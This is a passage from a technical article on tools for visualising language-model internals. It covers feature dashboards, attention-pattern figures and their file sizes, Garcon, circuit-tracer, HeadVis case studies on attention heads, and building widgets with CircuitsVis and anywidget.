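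In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found related problems with features from sparse autoencoders. They had one language model describe each feature and another score how well the description predicted the feature's activity. They repeated this with different collections of text and different random draws of activating examples for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as little as they would by chance. Changing the collection of text might reveal a real specialisation, such as a feature for computer code, but a second draw from the same collection should not change the ranking. A feature that a researcher displays because its description scored well may have ranked highly only because of which examples were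 drawn.

The strongest examples may also show only one of a neuron's meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron in different ranges, with limited overlap. In an image model, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature that responded weakly to the surface and lines of a tennis court and strongly to the ball, so someone who looked only at the top images would have called it a ball detector.

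### Sampling across the activation range

A better display includes weak and moderate examples as well as the strongest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for features from Gemma 2 9B, descriptions written from examples across the whole range of strengths, or from several bands of it, scored significantly better than those written from the top examples alone.

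*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes its descriptions from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It then tests them on separate articles, with examples in which the feature is inactive. Some of these are deliberately difficult because a similar feature is active in them. For the invented dog neuron, a sentence about a cat would be a difficult test. If the neuron also responds to that sentence, "animals" may be a better description.

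The way a researcher divides the activation range into bands affects what the examples show. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, with 900 activations below 1 and the other 100 spread between 1 and 10. If each band contains a quarter of the tokens, the lowest three bands all lie below 1, and the top band mixes weak activations with the strongest ones. Bands of equal width, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, show the upper range in more detail but make rare activations look as common as frequent ones. Printing the number of tokens in each band next to its examples corrects this.

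All the examples should also share one colour scale. If each sentence is scaled to its own maximum, an activation of 0.3 gets the same full colour as one of 9, and the reader cannot tell which examples are weak. Repeating the display with a second collection of text and with a random direction applies the two checks from the BERT study. A description of the neuron is much harder to explain as an accident of the sample if it fits both collections, including the weaker examples, and the random direction yields no equally convincing description.

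## Moving from one prompt to a dataset or a large model

The attention figure in TransformerLens' demonstration notebook contains 13,068 weights, for one layer of GPT-2 small and a text of 33 tokens. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the same call would send 12 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 12 million weights to the browser. That is about 900 times as many weights for a text about 30 times as long, because every extra token adds a row and a column to each head's grid.

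### When a figure outgrows the notebook

The size of the figure as JSON depends on how many characters each number takes. PyTorch usually stores weights as 32-bit numbers, which Python writes with many digits, so a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.10000000149011612. If the library writes every weight in full, a weight takes about 20 characters and a zero above the diagonal takes five, counting the comma and space after each.

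| Length of text | Weights on or below the diagonal | Zeros above it | Size as JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 tokens | 6,732 | 6,336 | 0.17 MB |
| 1,000 tokens | 6,006,000 | 5,994,000 | 150 MB |

The same layer takes up 48 MB in the kernel's memory, so writing it as text roughly triples its size. All twelve layers would take up 1.8 GB as text.

The browser has to read the whole 150 MB before it can draw anything. The page will probably become very slow, and the tab may run out of memory. Much of the detail wouldn't be visible anyway. A grid 200 pixels on each side has 40,000 pixels for a million weights, or one for every 25, so a stripe one cell wide may fade or disappear.

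Saving the notebook also saves the data with the rest of the figure's HTML, as happened with the greeting in the early TransformerLens notebook. The long-text figure would add 150 MB to the file, and everyone who opened the notebook would have to load it. Clearing the cell's output before saving keeps the file small, but the next reader then has to run the model to see the figure.

The simplest remedy is to send fewer heads. One head on 1,000 tokens takes about 12.5 MB. Another is to cut out a window, for example the last 100 tokens, which brings all twelve heads down to 1.5 MB:

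```python
window = pattern[:, -100:, -100:]
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=labels[-100:], attention=window)
```

The rows of this smaller grid no longer sum to 1, because some of the attention goes to tokens outside the window. An induction head whose earlier copy is 400 tokens back would look inactive. Running the model on only the last 100 tokens would give complete rows, but that is a different experiment because the input leaves out the earlier text.

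Rounding to three decimal places reduces the 150 MB to about 72 MB. The researcher has to convert the weights to 64-bit numbers first, with `pattern.double().round(decimals=3)`, because a 32-bit weight rounded to 0.1 still turns into the long number above. Rounding to fewer places is risky on long texts. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, and rounding to two places would turn the whole row into zeros.

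Summarising saves far more. These lines keep only the largest weight in each row and colour the text with it, for head 5:

```python
strongest = pattern[:, 1:, 1:].max(dim=-1).values
colored_tokens(labels[1:], strongest[5].tolist())
```

The figure needs 999 numbers instead of a million. It shows the tokens where the head attends strongly to something, and the researcher can then open a small window around one of them. The code leaves out the first row and column because the start marker would otherwise receive the largest weight from most positions.

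These remedies all apply when the researcher has already chosen a text and the machine running the notebook can also run the model.

### Running a large model on a server

Some language models are too large for one graphics processor (GPU), or even for one computer with several. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain how Anthropic dealt with this in an article released alongside their paper on transformer circuits. They built Garcon, a tool that runs the model on a server and lets notebooks connect to it. The researcher launches a server with a name and the location of the stored model, and the software works out the remaining settings, including the number of GPUs. One line then connects the notebook:

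```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")
```

Several people can share a server. If a researcher launches a server from a notebook, rerunning the cell reconnects to that server, which shuts down after an hour without use.

A Garcon model has named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, where researchers can read or change an activation. They do this with a probe, a short Python function that works like a hook but runs on the server. The function receives the activation and an object for saving results. If it returns a new activation, the model continues with that one, and if it returns nothing, the model continues with the original. A probe that saves only the length of each token's vector would look like this:

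```python
def save_length(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.length = tensor.norm(dim=-1)
```

On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, this probe would reduce the activations for a 1,000-token text from 768,000 numbers to 1,000 before anything left the server. Calling `rmodel.recordings()` in the notebook then retrieves the saved results.

Elhage and colleagues admit this takes more steps than looking up an activation after the run. They chose it because storing every activation of a large model would produce an enormous amount of data, while a probe saves only what the researcher asks for.

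Probes can also keep results from one text to the next. To find the texts that activate each neuron most, a probe stores the neuron's ten highest activations and replaces the lowest whenever a new text produces a higher one. Over a million tokens, one MLP layer of GPT-2 small produces 3.07 billion activations, or about 12 GB at four bytes each, but the ten highest for every neuron are only 30,720 numbers. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending back the full activations for each text would make this kind of search orders of magnitude slower.

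The server runs one process on each GPU. One process receives the researcher's request, passes it to the others, which run it in sync, and then gathers the results. Researchers don't need to know which GPU holds which part of the model. The code was about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software. Because the server runs any Python function its users send, the design is better suited to colleagues who trust each other than to the public.

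Anthropic also used Garcon for models small enough to run in a notebook. Keeping a model loaded on a server shortens what Elhage and colleagues call the "time to first plot".

Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website on top of Garcon. Their colleagues could look up dataset examples there, or edit a text and see the model's activations and attention patterns for the new version. A one-way PySvelte figure could not offer this live editing.

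Researchers outside Anthropic now have a similar tool, interp-engine, which Lin (2026) presents in *Introducing*. It runs the live features of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. It has 34 standard points for reading or changing activations, with the same names in every type of model. Lin reports that its throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more than 40 times that of Hugging Face's Transformers library.

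### Feature dashboards

A feature dashboard is a web page of results about one feature, calculated in advance from a large collection of texts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The software measures every feature's activation on every token and picks random texts from several ranges of activation strength. The page shows these texts with the active tokens highlighted, next to the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most.

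Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each as the source of its dashboard for one feature of Google's Gemma 3 4B. That makes about 122 million activations, most of them presumably zero. If the page shows twenty 50-token excerpts, the browser receives 1,000 of these activations. The feature is one of roughly 262,000 in its set, so a complete table of activations for the set would have about 32 trillion entries.

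Callum McDougall wrote the open-source library sae-vis to reproduce the dashboards Anthropic had published with its research on sparse autoencoders. *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) offers two views. One shows the texts that activate a chosen feature, and the other lists the features that score highest on a chosen prompt. Version 0.3.0 added a form of ablation. When the reader points at a token, the page shows how removing the feature changes the probability of the correct token. The software calculates these changes beforehand, so the reader can see them without running the model.

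McDougall no longer actively maintains sae-vis and points users to SAELens, a larger library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. SAELens uses its own fork of sae-vis. Neuronpedia used sae-vis extensively for its early dashboards. The site now has more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data.

When everything is calculated in advance, someone else has chosen the texts. The prompts for the Gemma feature come from two collections of chatbot conversations, which might contain few good examples for a feature for legal French. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, ran into this problem with a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Ordinary Python datasets contain comments and variable names with words the model had never seen, and the strongest examples made no sense. The examples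 became easier to interpret after the team removed or replaced those words.

The same model also needed a different page layout, because both its positive and negative activations are meaningful. One neuron had its highest activations on the keyword `for` and its lowest on the function `sorted`. A dashboard that showed only the highest activations would have left out half of what the neuron responds to.

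To test an explanation, a reader needs examples that nobody selected in advance. Neuronpedia therefore lets readers type a sentence and see whether the feature activates, running the model on its own servers. With the invented dog neuron, a reader could quickly try the sentence about a cat.

### Graphs from circuit-tracer

A dashboard describes one feature at a time, but a prediction usually depends on many features in different layers. The library circuit-tracer, which Hanna, Piotrowski and others developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, draws a graph of the features that contribute to a prediction. Its nodes include input tokens, features and candidate outputs, and each edge shows how much one node directly affects another. The features come from transcoders, small networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using only a few active features at a time. The graph also has error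 nodes for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders don't reproduce.

The calculation happens in Python. By default, Hanna and colleagues trace the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability. This produces a table of effects between every pair of nodes, which grows much like an attention grid. A text twice as long has about twice as many active features, so the table has about four times as many entries.

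Such a graph is too dense to read, so the researcher prunes it before displaying it:

```python
create_graph_files(graph_or_path=graph, slug="michael-jordan",
                   output_path="./graph_files/",
                   node_threshold=0.8, edge_threshold=0.95)
server = serve(data_dir="./graph_files/")
```

The thresholds keep enough nodes to account for 80 per cent of the influence and enough edges for 95 per cent. The first function writes the pruned graph to files, and the second starts a local server, a small program on the same machine that sends the files to a browser. A CircuitsVis call would put the data into the notebook instead.

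In the browser, a researcher can click a node to see what feeds into it, what it affects, and which examples activate its feature most strongly. They can also name features, group similar ones and pin the important ones to a smaller diagram. The page's URL records these choices, so the researcher can copy the selected features from it into the next Python experiment.

Hanna and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for Gemma 2 2B included a group of features for Texas, which suggested that the model first works out the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", with 30 per cent, and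 "Austin" fell to 9 per cent. Changes this large push the model well outside its normal range, but the answer moved to the capital of the intended state rather than to an arbitrary city.

Researchers can use the library with Gemma 2 2B in the free version of Google Colab. For a local machine, Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for the same model, or up to 40 GB for larger ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library together with a version on Neuronpedia, where readers can create graphs without writing code.

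The original graphs take the attention patterns as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B from the research group OpenMOSS that include attention features. Clicking on one of these features shows which pairs of features made it attend from one position to another.

### HeadVis: attention heads across a dataset

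The attention widgets in a notebook start with a text that the researcher picked. In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the researcher instead picks a head, and the tool shows the texts on which that head attends most strongly. Anthropic released HeadVis in May 2026 with case studies of heads in its language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

HeadVis has three parts. A Python script runs the model over a dataset once and saves measurements and example texts for every head. A web page, written in Svelte like PySvelte's components, displays the saved files. An optional server runs the model when results can't be computed in advance, such as for a newly typed sentence.

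The saved files avoid the problem of the 150 MB figure because each head has its own file, and the browser loads only the head on display. In its *headvis* code repository, Anthropic also tells users to save only the largest weights in each row, or those above a threshold, because "dense matrices blow up file sizes". Each weight is saved with its position in the grid, counted row by row as in PySvelte's NdArrays. For a 1,000-token text, keeping ten weights per row would reduce the grid from a million numbers to 10,000 weights and their positions.

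| View | What it displays |
|---|---|
| Head selector | A scatter plot of all heads, with measures such as the induction score on the axes |
| Dataset examples | Texts grouped by how strongly the head attends in them, with each token coloured by its largest weight |
| Top tokens | The destination and source tokens with the highest average attention |
| Projection | A plot that places similar query, key or output vectors close together |
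| Attributions | The pairs of features that account for one attention score, or for what the head then writes |
| Custom text | The head's attention on any sentence the researcher types |
| Head ranking | All heads in order of their attention from one chosen token to another |

The attributions explain a single attention score. If researchers approximate the residual stream at the destination and at the source as sums of features, the score breaks up into contributions from pairs of features:

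score(d, s) ≈ sum over i and j of a_i(d) × a_j(s) × w_ij

Here a_i(d) is the strength of feature i at the destination, a_j(s) is the strength of feature j at the source, and w_ij is how strongly the head's QK circuit links them. If two features have strengths of 3 and 2 and a link of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. HeadVis lists the pairs with the largest contributions. A second calculation does the same for the OV circuit, linking features at the source to features in the head's output.

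### Induction by rhyme

Luger and colleagues first looked for induction heads. Their induction score resembles the one Nanda calculated on repeated random tokens, but they measured it on ordinary text. Heads in early layers often copied exact repetitions. Some middle-layer heads also matched tokens that were only similar.

In a poem, one of these heads attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The attributions paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head had matched the rhyme instead of the word. As in an ordinary induction head, its OV circuit then promoted the token it had attended to, the line break.

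The team found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same place in two lists. The induction score can't identify this behaviour because it counts only exact matches. A heatmap like Nanda's would therefore rank these heads too low, and a test on random tokens would contain only exact copies for them to match.

### One head with three behaviours

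Earlier research at Anthropic had studied a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 track the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Dataset examples showed that the head also links the parts of years and long words. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

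These might have been three cases of a single rule that looked different in the text. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for its strongest token pairs and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. In all three plots, the years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters. PCA can mislead, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on attention, so the team treats it as a source of hypotheses. But the clusters and the token patterns together made the team fairly confident that the head does three unrelated things. Most of the examples they browsed fitted one of the three.

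Even then, their description of the year behaviour was partly wrong. The examples and attributions suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team put each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues don't explain the cutoff, and a single prompt can't show whether it would change in a different sentence. A researcher who only read examples would have missed the cutoff, because a few dozen examples are unlikely to include enough years from the 1990s to reveal it.

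The attributions for the next head suggested that it finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it when the model is about to repeat it. This happened in quizzes, sentiment classification and dialogues. Earlier work had described the head more narrowly, as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the dataset were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed at first to be another case of mixed behaviours, but the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud.

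Each of these cases used different features, so the similarity could have been superficial. Luger and colleagues examined what the head's key weights do to the feature for a correct answer. Other features for relevant content pointed in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights mapped them close together. By contrast, the closest neighbours of the line-width head's year features were all about years. The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head has only one behaviour, but they had checked only a few examples and had no description precise enough to test against the whole dataset.

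### The foreign city, and a cause hidden from the tokens

Another head attended mostly between names of places, people and teams. Some examples contradicted the obvious explanation that it connects names that belong together. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers typed themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi", who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to "Modrić", who did.

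Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was actually in a different country. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with random attention across the cities would do this in about 20 per cent. The team calls this behaviour same-set suppression.

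The head's weights show why it attends to the foreign city. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, the average was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. A country's own cities therefore get low attention scores, which leaves the foreign one with the highest.

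This rule worked much better on the artificial sentences than on the dataset. Some dataset examples had nothing to do with places, and others included only places from the same region. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though nothing about either token explains this.

The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned one other country, Ivory Coast. The attributions paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, lowered it to 0.10. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head suppresses matching countries, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.27 also means that something specific to Ivory Coast contributed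 much of the original weight.

It remained unclear how a feature for Zambia had reached the word "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Using the head ranking, the researchers found a head in an earlier layer that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features. The later head then read those features at "a". The two heads interact through the keys, like the previous-token head and the induction head, but here the information ended up on a word with no visible connection to Zambia. The later head's attention grid would not have revealed how it got there.

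### What HeadVis still can't do

All the case studies examine one pair of tokens at a time. Softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so a head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if there is one, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. If A scores 5 and B scores 2, A gets 95 per cent of the attention and B gets 5 per cent. Without A in the text, B gets all of it. B's attributions would be the same in both cases, because they explain only its score of 2, not how that score compares with A's. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use such rules. They also think that heads that attend over long distances are understudied.

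A larger problem is that a head may be the wrong unit to study. The line-width head seems to combine three units, and other behaviours may be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this spreading, called attention superposition, occurs in real language models, but they know of no confirmed example. For the line-width head, they propose finding the weights of three separate heads, each with one behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

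Better units may still be hard to describe. An MLP feature writes a single direction to the residual stream, which one list of promoted tokens can summarise reasonably well. A head can write many directions, and its queries and keys can match in many ways. Existing methods for splitting attention layers learn features that each write only one direction. They would split copying induction, which can repeat almost any token, into many features, even though it may be simpler to understand as one behaviour.

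### The open release and Neuronpedia's version

The public release of HeadVis contains the web page and exact descriptions of the files the page needs. The script and the server are mostly outlines that users have to complete for their own model, and Anthropic suggests having an AI model do this. The attributions also need a trained set of features.

Luger and colleagues list two tools from the foreign-city study as not included, the custom text view and the ranking of heads for a chosen token pair. The code repository describes how a server should handle newly typed sentences, so users can restore the custom text view by writing the server themselves. It has no equivalent for the ranking. Someone with only the saved files could still have discovered the three behaviours of the line-width head, but would have needed to write separate code to run the 185 sentences or swap the countries in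 that text.

Lin and Chanin extended the tool to 37 models on Neuronpedia in June 2026, with dashboards for more than 36,000 heads (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). In their example, they rank the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B by induction score and open one near the top. In a text that repeats the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each part of the name to the token that followed that part's previous occurrence. Users can link to any head, embed its page elsewhere or download the data.

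The site covers models that few researchers could run in a notebook. On *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B, readers can rank heads by induction score, previous-token score, attention from each token to itself, or entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Lin and Chanin used the same collection of texts, pile-uncopyrighted, for every model. This makes models easier to compare, but the collection may contain few good examples for a head that mainly matters in conversations.

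### Choosing between a cell, a local server and a hosted page

A notebook cell is the best place for a figure if the question concerns a few known texts and the data stays small. Ten megabytes is a reasonable limit, which at full precision is enough for one head on about 900 tokens or twelve heads on about 250. Because the model and the figure are in the same document, the researcher can change a line of code and check the figure again.

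A local server makes more sense once the reader needs to browse more data than the page can hold, or wants to type new text and see the model's response. It also suits unreleased models and confidential texts, because the data can stay on machines that the researcher controls. It takes longer to set up, since someone has to prepare the files and keep the program running.

If the model is public, a hosted page is worth checking before either of these. For a head in one of Neuronpedia's 37 models, a researcher can look at the dataset examples in a minute, without a GPU. If the examples suggest a rule, the researcher can then test it in a notebook on sentences written for the purpose, as Luger and colleagues did with the years and the foreign cities.

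## Writing, sharing and maintaining a widget

When no existing figure answers a question, the researcher has to write a new one. This often takes no JavaScript at all. The following function colours tokens with plain HTML:

```python
from html import escape
from IPython.display import HTML

def token_html(tokens, values, limit):
    spans = []
    for token, value in zip(tokens, values, strict=True):
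        rgb = "220,50,50" if value < 0 else "50,90,220"
        strength = min(abs(value) / limit, 1)
        spans.append(f'<span title="{value:.3f}" style="background-color:'
                     f'rgba({rgb},{strength:.2f})">{escape(token)}</span>')
    return HTML('<div style="white-space:pre-wrap">' + "".join(spans) + "</div>")
```

A value equal to `limit` gets the full colour, so figures for several neurons can share a scale. The `escape` function matters when the text contains source code or web pages. Without it, the browser could treat a token such as `<` as the start of an HTML tag, and part of the text might disappear.

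Browsers show an element's `title` attribute as a tooltip, so readers can point at a token to see its exact value. *Supporting Greater Interactivity in the IPython Visualization Ecosystem* (Martindale, Smith and Linville, 2024) gives tooltips as a simple example of "details on demand", which keeps a figure uncluttered by hiding details until the reader asks for them. Anything beyond a tooltip, such as highlighting a head's whole row when the reader points at a token, generally needs JavaScript.

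### Adding a component to CircuitsVis

A CircuitsVis component is worth the extra work when many people will use the figure or when it should also appear on ordinary web pages. For example, a group that often compares two neurons might want a component that shows the same sentence coloured twice, once for each neuron, on a shared scale.

TransformerLensOrg offers contributors a DevContainer, a preconfigured environment that opens in Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or in GitHub Codespaces, an online editor. Setting up a machine by hand requires Node with the package manager yarn, and Python with the package manager Poetry. The contributor then installs both halves of the library, running each line from the repository's main folder:

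```
cd react && yarn
cd python && poetry install --with dev
```

Jupyter needs a further command, `poetry install --with jupyter`. If a PyTorch bug makes this fail on an M1 MacBook, TransformerLensOrg recommends `poetry run pip install jupyter` instead.

The React component comes first, and the easiest start is a copy of the greeting in `react/src/examples/Hello.tsx`. The comparison figure could look like this:

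```tsx
import React from "react";

type Props = { tokens: string[]; first: number[]; second: number[] };

export function CompareTokens({ tokens, first, second }: Props) {
  const limit = Math.max(...first, ...second);
  const line = (values: number[]) => (
    <div style={{ whiteSpace: "pre-wrap" }}>
      {tokens.map((token, i) => (
        <span key={i}
              style={{ backgroundColor: `rgba(50, 90, 220, ${values[i] / limit})` }}>
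          {token}
        </span>
      ))}
    </div>
  );
  return <>{line(first)}{line(second)}</>;
}
```

`Props` lists the inputs and their types, `line` draws the sentence once, and the last statement draws it once for each neuron. With the two invented neurons from the discussion of colour scales, "dog" gets the full colour in the first line and 3 per cent of it in the second.

The tags inside the code are JSX, React's notation for HTML. Lists and numbers in JSX need braces, as in `tokens={["My", "tokens"]}`. TransformerLensOrg's short React example omits the braces, so it won't compile.

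Running `yarn storybook` in the `react` folder opens Storybook, which displays components in the browser with sample data and updates them as the code changes. It doesn't need a notebook or a model, so it is the quickest way to test awkward inputs, such as a line break as a token, a text of 1,000 tokens or activations that are all zero. The public demo page is also a Storybook, and the sample data can also serve as documentation.

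Once the package exports the component, the contributor writes a short Python function, using `python/circuitsvis/examples.py` as a guide:

```python
def compare_tokens(tokens, first, second):
    assert len(tokens) == len(first) == len(second)
    return render("CompareTokens", tokens=tokens, first=first, second=second)
```

Here `render` is the library's own function for producing the HTML. The names of the inputs must match those in the component exactly.

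Contributors should first run the new function in development mode, which uses their own copy of the component. Outside development mode, the figure stays blank until the component is on the CDN.

Finally, the maintainers have to accept the change and create a release on GitHub. An automated process then builds the library and uploads the Python package to PyPI, while the CDN takes the component from npm. A group that can't wait could use a fork, but it would have to publish the component on npm under another name and change the address in the Python code. Otherwise the fork's new function would still load the official file, which doesn't contain the new component.

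### Two-way figures with anywidget

CircuitsVis figures can't send a reader's choices back to Python. The ipywidgets library, which provides Jupyter's standard sliders, buttons and menus, can do this. But Martindale and colleagues point out that its built-in controls mostly report changed values, so they don't notify Python when the reader points at a table row or selects text. A clickable sentence requires a custom widget. To build one, developers used to have to set up a separate project with both Python and JavaScript tools and rebuild it after every change to the JavaScript. They also had to publish the Python and JavaScript parts separately and coordinate the releases.

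With anywidget, which Manz and colleagues wrote to solve these problems, a single Python class can contain the whole widget. The kernel sends the JavaScript to the browser, which loads it as a standard module. This is a minimal version of coloured tokens:

```python
import anywidget, traitlets

class TokenColors(anywidget.AnyWidget):
    _esm = """
    function render({ model, el }) {
      function draw() {
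        el.replaceChildren();
        const values = model.get("values");
        model.get("tokens").forEach((token, i) => {
          const span = document.createElement("span");
          span.textContent = token;
          span.style.whiteSpace = "pre-wrap";
          span.style.backgroundColor = `rgba(50, 90, 220, ${values[i]})`;
          span.onclick = () => {
            model.set("selected", i);
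            model.save_changes();
          };
          el.append(span);
        });
      }
      model.on("change:values", draw);
      draw();
    }
    export default { render };
    """
    tokens = traitlets.List([]).tag(sync=True)
    values = traitlets.List([]).tag(sync=True)
    selected = traitlets.Int(-1).tag(sync=True)
```

The browser calls `render` with two arguments. `el` is the empty space under the cell, and `model` gives access to the values shared with Python (it isn't the language model). The last three lines of the class define those shared values. When Python changes `values`, the browser redraws the sentence. When the reader clicks a token, `selected` changes in Python.

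The widget needs values between 0 and 1, which suits attention weights. With the labels and the layer 5 pattern from the induction example, a few more lines connect it to head 5:

```python
w = TokenColors(tokens=labels, values=[0.0] * len(labels))

def show_row(change):
    w.values = pattern[5, change["new"]].tolist()

w.observe(show_row, names="selected")
w
```

Clicking a token now colours the sentence by how much the head attends from that token to each of the others. For each click, Python sends only that token's row of the head's grid, which is about 20 KB for a text of 1,000 tokens. A one-way figure needs the whole 12.5 MB grid at the start. The function could also rerun the model with a head removed.

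Manz and colleagues included some features that help with larger widgets. Developers can turn on live updates, so that a change to the colours appears without rerunning the cell, and can send large arrays in binary form instead of as JSON. However, if the JavaScript is split across several local files, developers have to bundle them into one. A widget can load outside libraries from a web address, but it then depends on the network again.

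Developers adopted anywidget quickly. Manz and colleagues tracked the number of custom widget projects through daily GitHub searches, which they checked by hand, and reported a proliferation after anywidget's release. The charting library Altair adopted it, and existing widgets such as higlass-python moved to it. The project counts measure interest among developers, not how many people use the widgets. Stronger evidence is that the old template for JavaScript widgets has been deprecated since January 2024 and directs developers to anywidget. Martindale and colleagues, who work at two US national laboratories, also called anywidget influential, although they built their own tool on a different library, IPyVuetify. They mention IPyReact, which uses anywidget to wrap existing React components and might let a group reuse a CircuitsVis component in a two-way figure.

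| | Plain HTML | CircuitsVis | anywidget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a new figure | A Python function | A React component, a Python function and a release | A Python class that contains JavaScript |
| Source of the drawing code | None needed | The CDN | The kernel |
| Response to the reader | Tooltips | Whatever the component can do with the data it has | The same, and it can also run Python |
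| Reopened without a kernel | Works, even offline | Works with a network connection | Appears if the notebook contains the widget's saved state, but can't run Python |

If only one person needs a figure, plain HTML or anywidget is usually better because neither depends on a library release. But if CircuitsVis already has the right figure, using it saves the most work.

### Sharing a figure outside the notebook

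Once a team has set up its `config.py`, adding `.publish("~~/hello_world.html")` to a PySvelte figure saves it as a web page in the team's cloud storage. PySvelte can also post newly published figures to Slack by default. Anthropic considered this useful for pair programming and for helping colleagues discover each other's work.

CircuitsVis users can get a similar page by saving the HTML themselves:

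```python
figure = colored_tokens(labels, values)
html = figure._repr_html_().replace("circuitsvis/dist", "circuitsvis@1.43.3/dist")
with open("figure.html", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    f.write('<meta charset="utf-8">' + html)
```

The `replace` call adds a version number to the component's address if the address has none, so that a later release can't change the figure. The file contains all the tokens and values, including those the reader doesn't see, so a file made from confidential data is as confidential as the data itself.

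Opening this page requires a network connection. For an offline page, TransformerLensOrg's version for older browsers is more convenient because it is an ordinary script that can be pasted in full into the page. The published example contains the placeholder `{uuid}`, which has to be replaced with the container's identifier.

A saved notebook keeps a CircuitsVis figure's HTML, but some programs that display notebooks, such as GitHub's preview, don't run the script in it. Converting the notebook to another format can also break the figure. An older copy of the TransformerLens demonstration on a documentation site shows the `div` and `script` code as text instead of the greeting. A screenshot next to an important figure guards against both problems.

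Two-way widgets need more care because the notebook has to store their state as well as their place on the page. Debian's *embedding.md*, a copy of part of the ipywidgets documentation, recommends restarting the kernel and refreshing the page to clear old widgets, then creating the ones needed, choosing "Save Notebook Widget State" and saving the notebook. The "Embed widgets" menu item instead produces a web page, which isn't fully self-contained either because it loads RequireJS, a script loader, from a CDN.

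Larger tools can also work without a server if someone computes the results in advance. The HeadVis page checks for a file of saved results before it contacts a server. Luger and colleagues used this feature for their public demonstration, which includes stored attributions for a few examples from their article.

### Why a figure stays blank

Most failures leave an empty space under the cell, so the `hello` greeting is a good first test. If the greeting doesn't appear either, the notebook program isn't running the script or the browser can't get the file from the CDN. If it does appear, the fault is probably in the data or the particular component.

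The browser's console, a list of messages in its developer tools, usually narrows down the cause further. If a firewall blocks the CDN or the file is missing, the console shows a failed request. Cellucid's *Viewer embedding issues*, a troubleshooting page for another notebook viewer, advises users to confirm that the cell produced HTML, read the first error in the console, and then check that the browser, not just the kernel, can reach the viewer's address.

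Jupyter runs JavaScript in saved output only if the notebook is trusted, normally because the user ran the cells. A notebook from a colleague can therefore open with its text intact but its figures missing, possibly with no error message. Rerunning the cells fixes this, as does the command `jupyter trust` followed by the file name. The command lets every script in the saved output run, so it is only suitable for notebooks from a reliable source.

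Mismatched versions produce more specific error messages. If the downloaded file doesn't contain the component, as with an unreleased figure, the browser reports that the module has no export of that name. If the component is there but one of its inputs has been renamed, the browser usually reports an error about an undefined value. UNPKG, the CDN that CircuitsVis uses, advises developers to put the full version number in the address. It also accepts ranges, so `circuitsvis@1.43` would allow an update to 1.43.3 but not to 1.44.

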